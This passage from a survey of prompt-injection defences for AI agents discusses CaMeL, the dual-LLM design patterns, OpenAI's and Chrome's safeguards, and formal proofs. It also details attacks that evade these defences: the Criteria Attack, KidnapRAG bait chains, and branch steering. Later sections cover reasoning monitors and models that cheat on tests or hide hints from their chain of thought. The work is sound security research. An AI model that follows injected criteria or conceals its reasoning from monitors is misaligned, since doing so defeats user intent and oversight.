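S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is a grade from 0 to 1 for how fully the known strategies explain the attack. The program rebuilds its list of strategies every 25 training steps, so a new trick soon stops earning the bonus. This method produced 8,299 successful attacks on Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three collections, and the best defence in every row of the table, so a large collection is evidently not harmful in itself.

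The second half of PIPETTE changes how the defender learns. Before each action, the defender checks whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether its next step serves the user's request. The training software, which has access to the injection's location, also rewards individual words that the defender would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it. This gives more precise feedback than a single score for the whole task. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original.

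He and colleagues made about 250 adaptive attempts per task against three models and hijacked at most 4 of the 40 tasks on any of them. A small model generated those attacks, and a stronger one might succeed more often. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* sensibly advises buyers to ask how many distinct techniques a vendor's testing covered, since the number of successful attacks mainly reflects the amount of testing.

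GPT-Red may repeat itself less than PISmith did, because PISmith attacked a fixed model while GPT-Red's opponents kept learning. OpenAI noted in earlier work that automated red-teaming attackers often repeat known strategies, but in its GPT-Red announcement it claims diversity without measuring it. A count of distinct strategies, like the one by He and colleagues, would be a useful addition.

### Lower rates without a solution

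There is a good case that training will keep reducing the risk. OpenAI's failure rates have fallen with each recent release, and the company says that GPT-5.6 lost none of its normal abilities in the process. Anthropic's results have also improved. In an earlier browser test that allowed 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic found that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

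Yet OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, as it wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a December 2025 post about training its browser agent against an earlier automated attacker. The results since then are compatible with this view, because an untried attack could still succeed even as the failure rate falls. Attackers also benefit from progress in AI, as Gemini 4 Argon's double role in the *Agent Swarms* paper shows.

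Training can still make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. *SecPO* (2026) reports that adversarial training of Qwen3.6-27B cut attack success about tenfold and raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. This might deter someone who hopes to steal a few dollars from each of many victims, but it is unlikely to deter someone who wants a company's payment credentials. Most of the attacks that still worked would also be hard for a user to notice. In 75 of one group of 140, the agent also completed the user's task, often because the injection had described the unauthorised action as a necessary step.

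Willison now thinks the companies' training makes injections much harder to carry out. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

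## Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions: CaMeL

Training makes successful injections rarer, but the model that reads a stranger's email still chooses what the agent does next. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates reading untrusted text from choosing actions. Its system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), surrounds unmodified language models with ordinary software. The design assumes that an attacker can fool any model that reads the attacker's text, and it ensures that a fooled model can't add actions of its own.

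### The four parts

CaMeL builds on a proposal that Willison made in April 2023 for an assistant with two language models. One takes the user's request and controls the tools, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. The first model never reads the second model's output. It refers to each result by a label, which ordinary software later replaces with the text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how Debenedetti and colleagues found and closed a gap in his design.

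In CaMeL, the first model, called the planner, reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program specifies which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions. The planner finishes it before the agent opens any email or file.

The second model, called the quarantined model, works like a function inside that program. It receives some text and a question and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as an email address. An injection in the text can make the answer false, but the quarantined model can't call a tool or send the planner a message.

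An interpreter, which is conventional code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value calculated from other values inherits their tags, so an address taken from an email stays marked as coming from that email, however many steps later the program uses it. Security researchers have worked on this technique, called information-flow tracking, since the 1970s.

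The fourth part is a set of policies, which are short functions that people write for the tools. Before each call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their tags to the tool's policy, which allows or blocks the call.

### Sending Bob his document

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. The planner might write this:

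```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose someone has added an instruction to the notes to send the document to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, this instruction would enter the same context as the user's request, and the agent might follow it. The agent might even follow an instruction to forward the whole mailbox. In CaMeL, the quarantined model may also follow the injected instruction, but it can only return the outsider's address in the program's third line. It can't add a step that forwards the mailbox, because the program's five steps are already fixed.

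In Willison's account, the email policy then lets the interpreter send the message only if the recipient is trusted. The outsider's address is unknown, so the software asks the user to approve it, which gives the user a chance to notice that it isn't Bob's. Willison's original design, which had two models but no tags, would have sent the document to the outsider.

Bob's real address also comes from the notes and carries the same tags, so a policy that refused every address from an untrusted file would block the legitimate email as well as the theft. The policy needs to compare the address with something the attacker can't edit, such as the user's contacts or the list of people who have access to the document.

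An attacker could also change the document's name, and the program might then send a salary spreadsheet to Bob's correct address. A policy that checked only whether Bob was a known contact would allow this, but one that checked whether he had permission to read the file would block it. If Bob had permission to read both files, he would get the wrong document under either policy.

### The guarantee and its price

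CaMeL provides two guarantees. The first, which Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call control flow integrity in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, is that the planner alone determines which calls the program contains, in what order and under what conditions. This holds even if the quarantined model follows every injection it reads. The second is that the interpreter never makes a call that a policy forbids, so the protection it gives depends on the quality of the policies. Neither guarantee ensures that the values in the program are true.

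Both promises also depend on the user's request being free of malicious instructions. A user who pastes a passage from a malicious website into the request exposes the planner to the attacker's text. The planner also has to interpret the request correctly, because the interpreter will run a wrong program just as it would a correct one.

In the later version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give 67% for the first version. The seven-point loss looks modest compared with the effect of PIGuard, the most resistant filter that Nasr and colleagues tested, which reduced one agent's completed tasks by almost half, although the two studies differ in their models and set-up. The 77% measures only usefulness. The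 case for CaMeL's security rests on its design, so it doesn't depend on how hard anyone has tried to attack it, provided that the code has no mistakes.

CaMeL also uses more tokens than an ordinary agent. Foerster and colleagues found that a version for operating computers used 1.88 times as many as without the defence. They also tested FIDES, a related system whose planner chooses one action at a time without seeing the tools' results. FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it sends the planner the whole history at every step. Some of CaMeL's extra cost can be recovered by using a small, cheap model as the quarantined model, since reading is easier than planning. Willison adds that this model could run on the user's own computer, which would keep the user's files hidden from the company that supplies the planner.

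### Where the design fits badly

Somebody has to write and update the policies. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect an organisation with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still struggles to think such policies through, so he is nervous about leaving them to ordinary users.

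When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user, and users tire of being asked. Willison points out that fatigue can affect even the most careful people, citing Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that reviewing an email is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant. Even an alert user would miss data hidden in characters that the screen doesn't display.

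Security also depends on exactly what the user approves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an agent whose model can still insert its own tool calls. Alice approves a reply to an email, and her approval permits whatever message the agent sends next. An injected call can run first and use up the approval to send her private data, after which the software blocks her reply. If her approval covers only the exact text of the reply, the injected call can send nothing else.

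Some tasks don't suit CaMeL because their steps depend on untrusted content. The planner can't write a program for "do everything on my to-do list", for example, without reading the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email and calendar assistant will rarely face this problem. That seems right for a request like "tell my regular collaborators that I'm away next week", where the program can loop over recipients it doesn't yet know. But it seems less likely to hold for people who mainly want an assistant to deal with whatever has arrived in their inbox.

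Even when CaMeL fits the task well, a permitted action can carry false content. If the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, an injection in a calendar entry can rewrite the schedule, though it can't change the recipient. The Criteria Attack, described in the next section, similarly works within permitted actions.

### Six patterns with less machinery

A developer with a narrower product may not need all of CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which restricted agents are still useful. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to different degrees.

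| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
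| Dual LLM | A planner handles the quarantined model's answers only by label | Falsify those answers |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the choice of action, but not the reply |

In the third pattern, a model that reads untrusted text can give only a narrow answer. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. If one model read all the files, instructions in a malicious file could make it send other files to an attacker. If a separate model reads each file and can answer only "invoice" or "not an invoice", a malicious file can at most be mistaken for an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by writing a fake invoice.

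Committing to a list of tools gives much less protection when the tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that tidies a user's files and has committed to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

### Guards in ChatGPT and Chrome

OpenAI and Google have both put software limits around agents whose planners do read untrusted text. These agents can change their plans as they go, so they can handle tasks that CaMeL can't, but they lose control flow integrity.

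OpenAI's March 2026 post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* describes source-sink analysis. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent (the source) and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link (the sink). OpenAI has largely given up on blocking every source. It says that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people, and that recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. Outside researchers reported one injection in 2025 that was disguised as a routine email about staff records. It worked half the time in testing.

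The company therefore also guards the sinks. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) covers attacks that hide private data in web addresses, as EchoLeak did. A safeguard called Safe Url is meant to detect when an address would pass on something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the link and tells the agent to find another way. The same check covers OpenAI's research agent and its browser, Atlas. An OpenAI help page gives a harmless example, a car-search link that reveals that the user lives in London. ChatGPT uses earlier scans of a website to decide whether to ask, and it always asks about links to sites that have opted out of scanning.

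Safe Url checks only for information leaving the conversation. If an injection caused the agent to delete a file, Safe Url wouldn't detect it, and the user would depend on the model's training and other safeguards. The March post doesn't report how often Safe Url misses a leak.

Google's Chrome browser checks its agent's actions more broadly. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each action the planner proposes and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, says the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design.

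Unlike CaMeL's planner, Chrome's reads the page before proposing actions for the critic to check. An injection can therefore make it propose anything, and the user's safety then depends on the judgement of another model, the critic. The critic should work well against a bank transfer during a search for T-shirts. It will probably work less well against an injection that steers the agent to a dishonest T-shirt seller, because the description of that action fits the user's goal. The critic's limited view of the page protects it from injections but also removes evidence it might need.

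Conventional code enforces some of Chrome's other limits. For each task, the browser is meant to keep one list of websites that the agent may read and another of those where it may also click and type. A gating function that never reads web content decides which sites are relevant. The first release had only the second list. When the model makes up a web address, Chrome allows it only if it is a known public one. This blocks the obvious way of hiding data in a link, although an agent's choice among several public pages could still reveal a little. The agent asks for confirmation before it opens banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password or completes a purchase, so Chrome's users may tire of approvals as well.

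### Agents that operate a computer

CaMeL was designed for tools with clear meanings, such as one that sends an email to a stated address. Some agents instead work by looking at the screen, moving the pointer and typing. They normally look at the screen again after every action, which exposes the planner to whatever is on it. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write the whole program in advance, without seeing the screen, including a branch for each situation that might come up. While the program runs, a quarantined model answers questions about screenshots, such as whether a login page is showing, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

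On AgentDojo, CaMeL's programs averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks in applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice, they averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches, and about half of each program was fallbacks that a given run never used.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, and it counts a task as solved if any of five programs worked. The first program worked on only 28% of the tasks. The undefended agent was also limited to 15 steps per task and scored 37.7% on the benchmark, well below its published 58.1% with 50 steps, so the defence may reduce performance by more than the 57% figure suggests. The reported 19% improvement for a small open model also counts success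 within three attempts. On first attempts, the small model did slightly worse with CaMeL than without it. Still, the agent solved some tasks by planning without seeing the screen, which many people would have expected to fail almost completely, and the results improved with stronger planners.

The larger problem is that an attacker can exploit the program's branches. An injection can't add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model misread the screen, so that the interpreter takes a branch the planner wrote for a harmless purpose. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, many programs include a step to dismiss cookie notices. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website.

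Policies are little help here. A policy for an email tool can check the recipient, but a click at a given point on the screen could log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. Foerster and colleagues left policies out of their system for this reason. They tried two cross-checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but attacks they tailored to these checks got past both. An attack that needs several coordinated deceptions, such as redirecting a money transfer, should be harder to carry out than one that exploits a routine step.

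Other researchers are extending CaMeL to groups of agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines how an injection stored in a database can cross from one agent to another.

### What a proof can establish

The interpreter, the policies and the planner's program are all code, so researchers can prove statements about them in ways they cannot yet for a large language model. Narisetty and colleagues class CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems as new examples of classical integrity protection, in which fixed rules outside the model control what it can do. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists what would most improve AI security. Permission systems for agents ranked third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth, though some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from these priorities.

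One approach is to check the planner's program before it runs. CaMeLoT, the system by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a tool that examines every path through them. A rule for a payment tool looks like this:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a value is tainted if it depends on untrusted data. The rule therefore forbids the program from sending money when untrusted data could have affected the recipient or the amount. If some path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path, and the planner uses it to repair the program. CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement such as "close every ticket you open", which CaMeLoT can check.

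A check made before the program runs can't use the actual values. The program for Bob's request would break a rule against untrusted recipients even if nobody had tampered with the notes, because the address comes from the quarantined model. Nikolaou and colleagues leave rules that depend on these values to CaMeL's policies. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

Dongol proves more general results about what an attacker can learn. He compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that runs the same program under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an injection never lets an attacker distinguish two versions of the user's secrets that the attacker couldn't also distinguish using the reference agent. For example, if an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an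 injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing new, since the attacker could have asked for a meeting. The assistant fails the test if an injection can obtain a password reset code, because the reference agent wouldn't have revealed it.

A proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof) verified his results for 25 small model agents. The agent with two models and no tags leaks. With tags like CaMeL's, it doesn't leak no matter what the quarantined model answers, as long as the attacker can't see which requests the agent makes. But the tagged agent also refuses to send the honest reply, much as a crude policy would block any message to Bob. A third agent has tags but lets an untrusted answer determine which branch the program takes, and it leaks. Whether the agent makes a call can reveal something even if the call contains no tagged data.

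Dongol's main theorem concerns a simpler defence. When the agent first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could call. This defence makes any program relatively secure, provided that each injection causes a single call and that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys. It would also make Bob's request impossible, because the agent would lose its email tool when it opened the notes. Dongol points out that software that refuses every call also passes his test, so developers need to measure usefulness separately.

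The definition can also be too permissive. Suppose an assistant lets anyone guess a four-digit code once and says whether the guess was right. An injection that revealed the whole code would still count as relatively secure, because for any two codes, some guess would tell them apart. Dongol offers a stricter definition that avoids this problem, and the defence in his main theorem satisfies it.

These theorems apply to a real product only if it meets their assumptions. Every tool call and every piece of untrusted text must pass through the checking software. Attackers must not be able to write to sources that the system treats as trusted, so a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations cannot count as trusted. Showing the user an answer must have no effect that an attacker can observe, such as loading an image. EchoLeak broke this last assumption, so such a proof would not have applied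 to Copilot as it then worked.

The proofs don't cover whether the model does its job well. Dongol leaves out the correctness of the planner, as well as injections that make an agent do damage without revealing anything. When a program requests a summary from the model, he treats the answer as the output of an arbitrary function. The theorems can therefore hold however careless the model is, but they don't establish that a summary is accurate. If the user knows two trusted people called Bob and the quarantined model picks the wrong one, all the proven guarantees still hold.

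## Changing the criteria instead of the task: the Criteria Attack

Suppose a company uses a language model to separate spam from legitimate email. A spammer could add a line telling the model to stop checking for spam and answer "legitimate". Developers train models to resist such commands, and software can detect when a model has abandoned its task. But the spammer could instead add a notice saying that, after an update, only messages with active links count as spam. A model that accepts the notice still checks for spam and applies the new rule correctly, but it lets the spammer's email through because the email contains no links.

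Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) use this example in *Reasoning Hijacking* to introduce a type of attack that changes the model's answer without changing the operator's instruction or injecting text that directly commands an answer or a different task. They contrast reasoning hijacking with goal hijacking, in which the injected text tells the model to do something else. Their version of reasoning hijacking, the Criteria Attack, was published in January 2026.

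### Why a model adopts someone else's criteria

An instruction to detect spam rarely defines spam exactly, so the model must fill in the details. It often lists criteria, checks the email against them, and then gives its answer. Since a model predicts each token from everything before it, the criteria it has written influence the answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that a list of criteria in the email can replace the model's own list, because the model treats it as a useful step in its reasoning and not as a claim to check.

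They did not test this explanation directly, but their examples fit it. In one, a reviewer called a film the worst they had ever seen, complained about the graphics and told readers to avoid it. The injected text defined negative reviews as only those criticising the plot or a lack of originality. Google's open model Gemma-3-27B described the review as highly critical, but found no complaint about the story and classified it as positive.

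### Choosing criteria that the target fails

The attacker needs criteria that sound reasonable but that the target email doesn't meet. To find them, an attacking model reads labelled emails and lists reasons for each label. Software groups similar reasons and keeps about twenty representative ones per label. For spam, these include a generic greeting, unrealistic promises and outdated dates. The attacking model then checks which of these reasons don't apply to the target email.

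Almost any spam email lacks some of these features, because they are typical of spam but not necessary. An unsolicited advertisement for logo design is still spam if it has no generic greeting and no phone number. The attack adds text to the end of the email that lists two of the missing features as the only criteria for spam, then works through a made-up check that ends in the wrong label. The text's claims about the email can all be true, but it wrongly treats common features of spam as required ones.

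The attacker doesn't need the company's own emails to prepare this attack. When Liu and colleagues took their criteria from 1,000 emails invented by a language model, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time on Gemma, compared with 96.1% for criteria taken from real emails.

### Results on five open models

The experiments covered 1,000 emails, 1,000 Wikipedia comments that the model had to classify as toxic or not, and 2,000 film reviews. Five open models, with roughly 4 to 30 billion parameters, took turns as attacker and target. The attack success rate is

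(correct answers that the attack makes wrong) / (all answers that were correct without the attack)

This counts changes in both directions, so it includes legitimate emails that the model switched to classifying as spam, which would not help a spammer.

The table gives percentage success rates for spam detection by Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models. The instruction defence adds a warning about malicious text and an instruction to concentrate on the email. The reminder adds an instruction not to follow commands in the email, and the sandwich defence repeats the task after the email. The combined attack inserts a fake answer, followed by a command to ignore the model's instructions.

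| Attack | No defence | Instruction | Reminder | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined (changes the goal) | 100.0 | 64.2 | 95.8 | 79.0 |
| Topic Attack (changes the goal) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Criteria Attack | 92.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 94.2 |
| Criteria chosen at random | 89.7 | 82.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| Criteria without fake reasoning | 59.2 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 67.2 |

The instruction defence cut the combined attack's success by more than a third but hardly affected the Criteria Attack. It had no effect on the Topic Attack, which invents a conversation that leads gradually from the email to the attacker's command. So an attack can change the goal and still get past these defences. But the Topic Attack needs about twice as much text and was less consistent on Gemma. There, the instruction defence reduced its success on film reviews to 45.6%, while the Criteria Attack stayed above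 93% in every setting.

Choosing criteria that the email really fails made little difference in this test, perhaps because the fake reasoning includes a claim that the email fails them either way. The choice of criteria mattered more for film reviews, where using random ones cut the attack's success rate on Qwen3-4B from 78.2% to 42.1%.

The attack depends heavily on its fake reasoning, since the criteria alone succeeded only 45.5% of the time on Gemma. This complicates the interpretation. In the full attack, the reasoning is written in the first person, sits inside tags and states what the label should be. That stretches the condition that no injected text commands an answer, and some of the effect may come from imitating the model's own voice, as in the role confusion experiments. Liu and colleagues therefore removed the tags and the stated conclusion, and the attack still succeeded 92.3%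 of the time on Gemma. But the remaining text was still in the first person, with a claim to follow "system settings" and a statement that the email failed a criterion.

Even that figure should be compared with the effect of meaningless text, since adding 201 tokens of it changed 30.7% of Gemma's correct answers. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, because random text is a common sign of spam. False criteria alone therefore seem to have a modest effect on Gemma. The attack becomes reliable when the attacker adds a claim of authority and a worked example of how to apply the criteria.

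Liu and colleagues also tested two models trained to resist injected instructions. With StruQ, the Criteria Attack succeeded 47% to 59% of the time, depending on the task, while none of the six goal-changing attacks exceeded 40%. The results for SecAlign are less clear. On spam, the Criteria Attack succeeded 55.3% of the time, but the Topic Attack reached 84.8%. On toxic comments, both succeeded about 15% of the time. These results support the claim that training against commands leaves a gap, though the gap is much smaller for some tasks than for others.

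### Do larger models have the same weakness?

These were small models choosing between two labels, so the percentages don't carry over to a large model writing a report or operating tools. Results varied even among the five models, with GPT-OSS-20B unusually resistant on toxic comments and Qwen3-30B on film reviews. Across the 15 combinations of model and task, the attack tended to succeed more often where the model was more accurate without it (r = 0.62). Liu and colleagues think models do well on easy tasks by using shortcuts, which the attack replaces with a different shortcut, but 15 data points from three tasks are weak evidence for this.

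*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a related experiment that includes much stronger models. The researchers tested injected instructions to give an answer close to the right one. For example, if a user wants an announcement for a 10 a.m. workshop, the injected instruction is to write the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. They compared these with ordinary injections, which are instructions to produce something unrelated, such as an advertisement, and allowed three attempts of either kind.

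On language tasks, requests for a slightly wrong answer succeeded more often than unrelated requests on all seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Nasr and colleagues had also attacked, success rose from 3.2% to 36.7%. These results show that a low failure rate on unrelated requests is weak evidence that a model will resist changes that stay within the task. They don't show that large models accept false criteria, because the injections are explicit instructions. The researchers also switched off or limited the models' reasoning, which may have made some of them easier to mislead.

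### Redirecting a chain of searches: KidnapRAG

An agent researching a question may search and read the results several times before it answers. If a document misleads it, it has a chance to recover by returning to the user's question and looking elsewhere. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that prevents this recovery using only documents that the attacker publishes.

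A bait document matches a search the agent is likely to make. In one example, the user asks whether two plant names both refer to orchids. The bait claims that one of the names is invalid and sends the agent to look up a quotation from an invented person. Only the attacker's documents mention that person, so they dominate the results of the next search. Each further document gives a reason to continue and suggests another search, until the last one supplies the attacker's answer.

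The table shows results in per cent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The last three columns show how often the attacker's answer appeared when the agent had a defence. RAGDefender filters suspicious documents out of the search results.

| Model | Correct, no attack | Correct, attacked | Attacker's answer | With sandwich | With Spotlighting | With RAGDefender |
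|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 20 | 39 | 28 | 28 | 47 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 20 | 64 | 66 | 22 | 40 |
| QwQ-32B | 71 | 35 | 51 | 18 | 17 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 68 | 46 | 23 | 14 | 20 | 4 |

The undefended success rates somewhat favor the attack, since each is the best result from five chain lengths tried on that model. With QwQ-32B, success was 19% with no intermediate documents, 51% with three and 31% with four. But the chain itself clearly matters. When Choi and colleagues put all the content into one document, success fell from 51% to 6% on QwQ-32B and from 39% to 12% on Qwen2.5-32B.

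KidnapRAG doesn't meet Liu and colleagues' definition of reasoning hijacking, because its last document tells the agent what to answer. Without that document, the attacker's answer never appeared, but Qwen2.5-32B answered only 24% of the questions correctly. The other documents had led the agent so far from the question that it usually couldn't answer it, although nothing had told it to give a wrong answer.

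Many research products display their searches, which helps an attacker write the bait. When the attacker couldn't see the searches, the attack's success rate fell to 38% on QwQ-32B but stayed at 23% on DeepSeek-R1-32B. Getting the agent to find the documents is a harder problem. The experiments placed them in a collection that the agent searched, whereas on the open web they would have to compete with established sites.

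### Why checking the goal is not enough

Some defences check whether an agent is still doing what the user requested, and the hijacked spam filter is. Liu and colleagues showed this by adding small requirements to Gemma's instructions, such as replying in a certain format or beginning with a greeting. Under the Criteria Attack, Gemma met three of the four requirements 98% of the time. Under the goal-changing attacks, it met none of them more than half the time. These results show that a monitor looking for an abandoned task would find little, though following a format doesn't prove the paper's claim that the model's intentions are intact.

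Definitions of prompt injection can have the same gap. *SoK* (2026), a classification of such attacks, assumes that every injection gives an instruction, and treats a false premise as one of the reasons offered for obeying it. The Criteria Attack's only direct instruction, to reason step by step, is harmless in itself, and the false criteria and made-up check change the answer.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call the missing property judgment integrity. If q is the user's request, d the material the agent must read, and J the resulting decision, they require that

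J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every irrelevant addition δ, meaning one that would not change a correct reasoner's answer. For example, a paper's claim to be the best in its field should not improve its score from an automated reviewer. They rate CaMeL as fully protecting the choice of actions and the flow of data but not judgment, since a wrong label can pass through a permitted action. Separating the reader from the planner can't solve this, because the untrusted text is also the evidence that the decision depends on.

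The definition sets a clear goal but is hard to apply, because someone has to decide what is irrelevant. Rules for spam filters make an email suspicious, for example, so a good filter might well change its answer when it sees them. The definition also fits slanted evidence poorly. If a bank's model sees only misleading market reports, it could reach the wrong conclusion even if it reasons carefully.

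### Fixing the criteria and asking for evidence

Developers may not be able to stop this attack by stating the criteria in the trusted instructions. Liu and colleagues' experiment partly tested this defense. The instructions for toxic comments defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, offensive, hateful, threatening or similar, but the attack still succeeded 89.9% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 93.7% on Gemma. In one example, Gemma described a comment as highly offensive and then cleared it because it didn't meet the attacker's narrower definition.

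A developer could enforce the criteria more firmly by using ordinary software to send the model a separate yes-or-no question about each criterion and calculate the label from the answers. The calculation would then not include any extra criterion in the email. The attacker could still try to falsify individual answers, and a fixed formula would lose some of the flexibility that makes a language model useful for this work. Liu and colleagues did not test such a system.

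Another possibility is to make the model justify its decision. *ARGUS* (2026), a defence for agents, lets an agent base a decision on what it reads only if the whole chain of reasons behind the decision is benign. Against the Criteria Attack, the model would have to show where its criterion came from. Showing that the email fails the criterion wouldn't help, because the attack picks criteria that the email really does fail. The only source for the rule about links is the email itself, but a model that confuses sources might still believe the email's claim to be quoting the system's settings.

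### A monitor for faulty reasoning steps

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) proposed checking a model's reasoning while the model writes it. A second language model reads each step with the original problem and all earlier steps. It checks for nine kinds of error, including misreading the problem, leaving out a condition, invalid logic, contradictions, endless repetition and drifting from the goal. If it finds one, it stops the first model.

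The best version used Google's Gemini-3-Flash. It identified the first faulty step in 87.11% of 450 flawed chains of reasoning, compared with 63.11% when the researchers removed the list of error types from its prompt. The 193 sound chains all came from mathematics problems, and it raised a false alarm on two of them (1.04%). With a sample this small, the true rate could be nearly 4%. At a 1% false alarm rate, a spam filter's monitor would interrupt about 100 of every 10,000 sound decisions.

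Wang and colleagues also ran a weaker monitor, based on GPT-4o, during two attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2. One attack put corrupted worked examples in the prompt, and the monitor cut its success rate from 78% to zero. The other planted a wrong answer before the model began to reason, and the monitor cut its success rate from 30% to 3%. These are good results, but the model still gives no correct answer when the monitor stops it.

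The Criteria Attack would probably be harder to catch. In a mathematics problem, the monitor can check each step against the question. But once a model accepts that only emails with links are spam, it follows that an email without links isn't. The error is accepting the premise, so the monitor would have to recognise that as a misreading of the task or a missing condition. Gemini-3-Flash located 94% of misreadings but only 42% of missing conditions, its worst result for any type of error. If the monitor also reads the email, the false criteria might mislead it too. The paper's abstract claims resilience against attackers who adapt, but its discussion leaves this question to further research.

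Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's attention (how heavily it draws on each part of its context) instead. Under the Criteria Attack, attention to the original instruction dropped on all three tasks, but less than under the goal-changing attacks. This method needs access to the model's internals, but unlike Wang and colleagues' monitor, it doesn't depend on the written reasoning being complete.

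## Whether written reasoning shows what drove an answer: the hint experiments

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch a bad influence only if the reasoning gives some sign of it. Developers read chains of thought because they can show things that actions may not, such as whether an agent failed a task by mistake or on purpose. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which monitors with access to coding agents' reasoning caught more cheating on tests than monitors that saw only actions and outputs.

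But a model's written reasoning need not be complete. A hint in the question can affect the answer directly as well as through the written steps, and training that rewards only correct answers doesn't penalise a model for leaving the hint out of its reasoning. In one example from *CRoS* (2026), seven trained models each correctly answered 1 to a number puzzle. When the question included a hint that the answer was 0, all seven switched to 0, and most justified that answer without mentioning the hint.

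Written reasoning can also be wrong when the answer is right. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in a written step, never correct it in writing, and still reach the correct answer. Following the written steps literally would give a different answer, so the model must have done some of its reasoning outside the text.

### Counting disclosed hints

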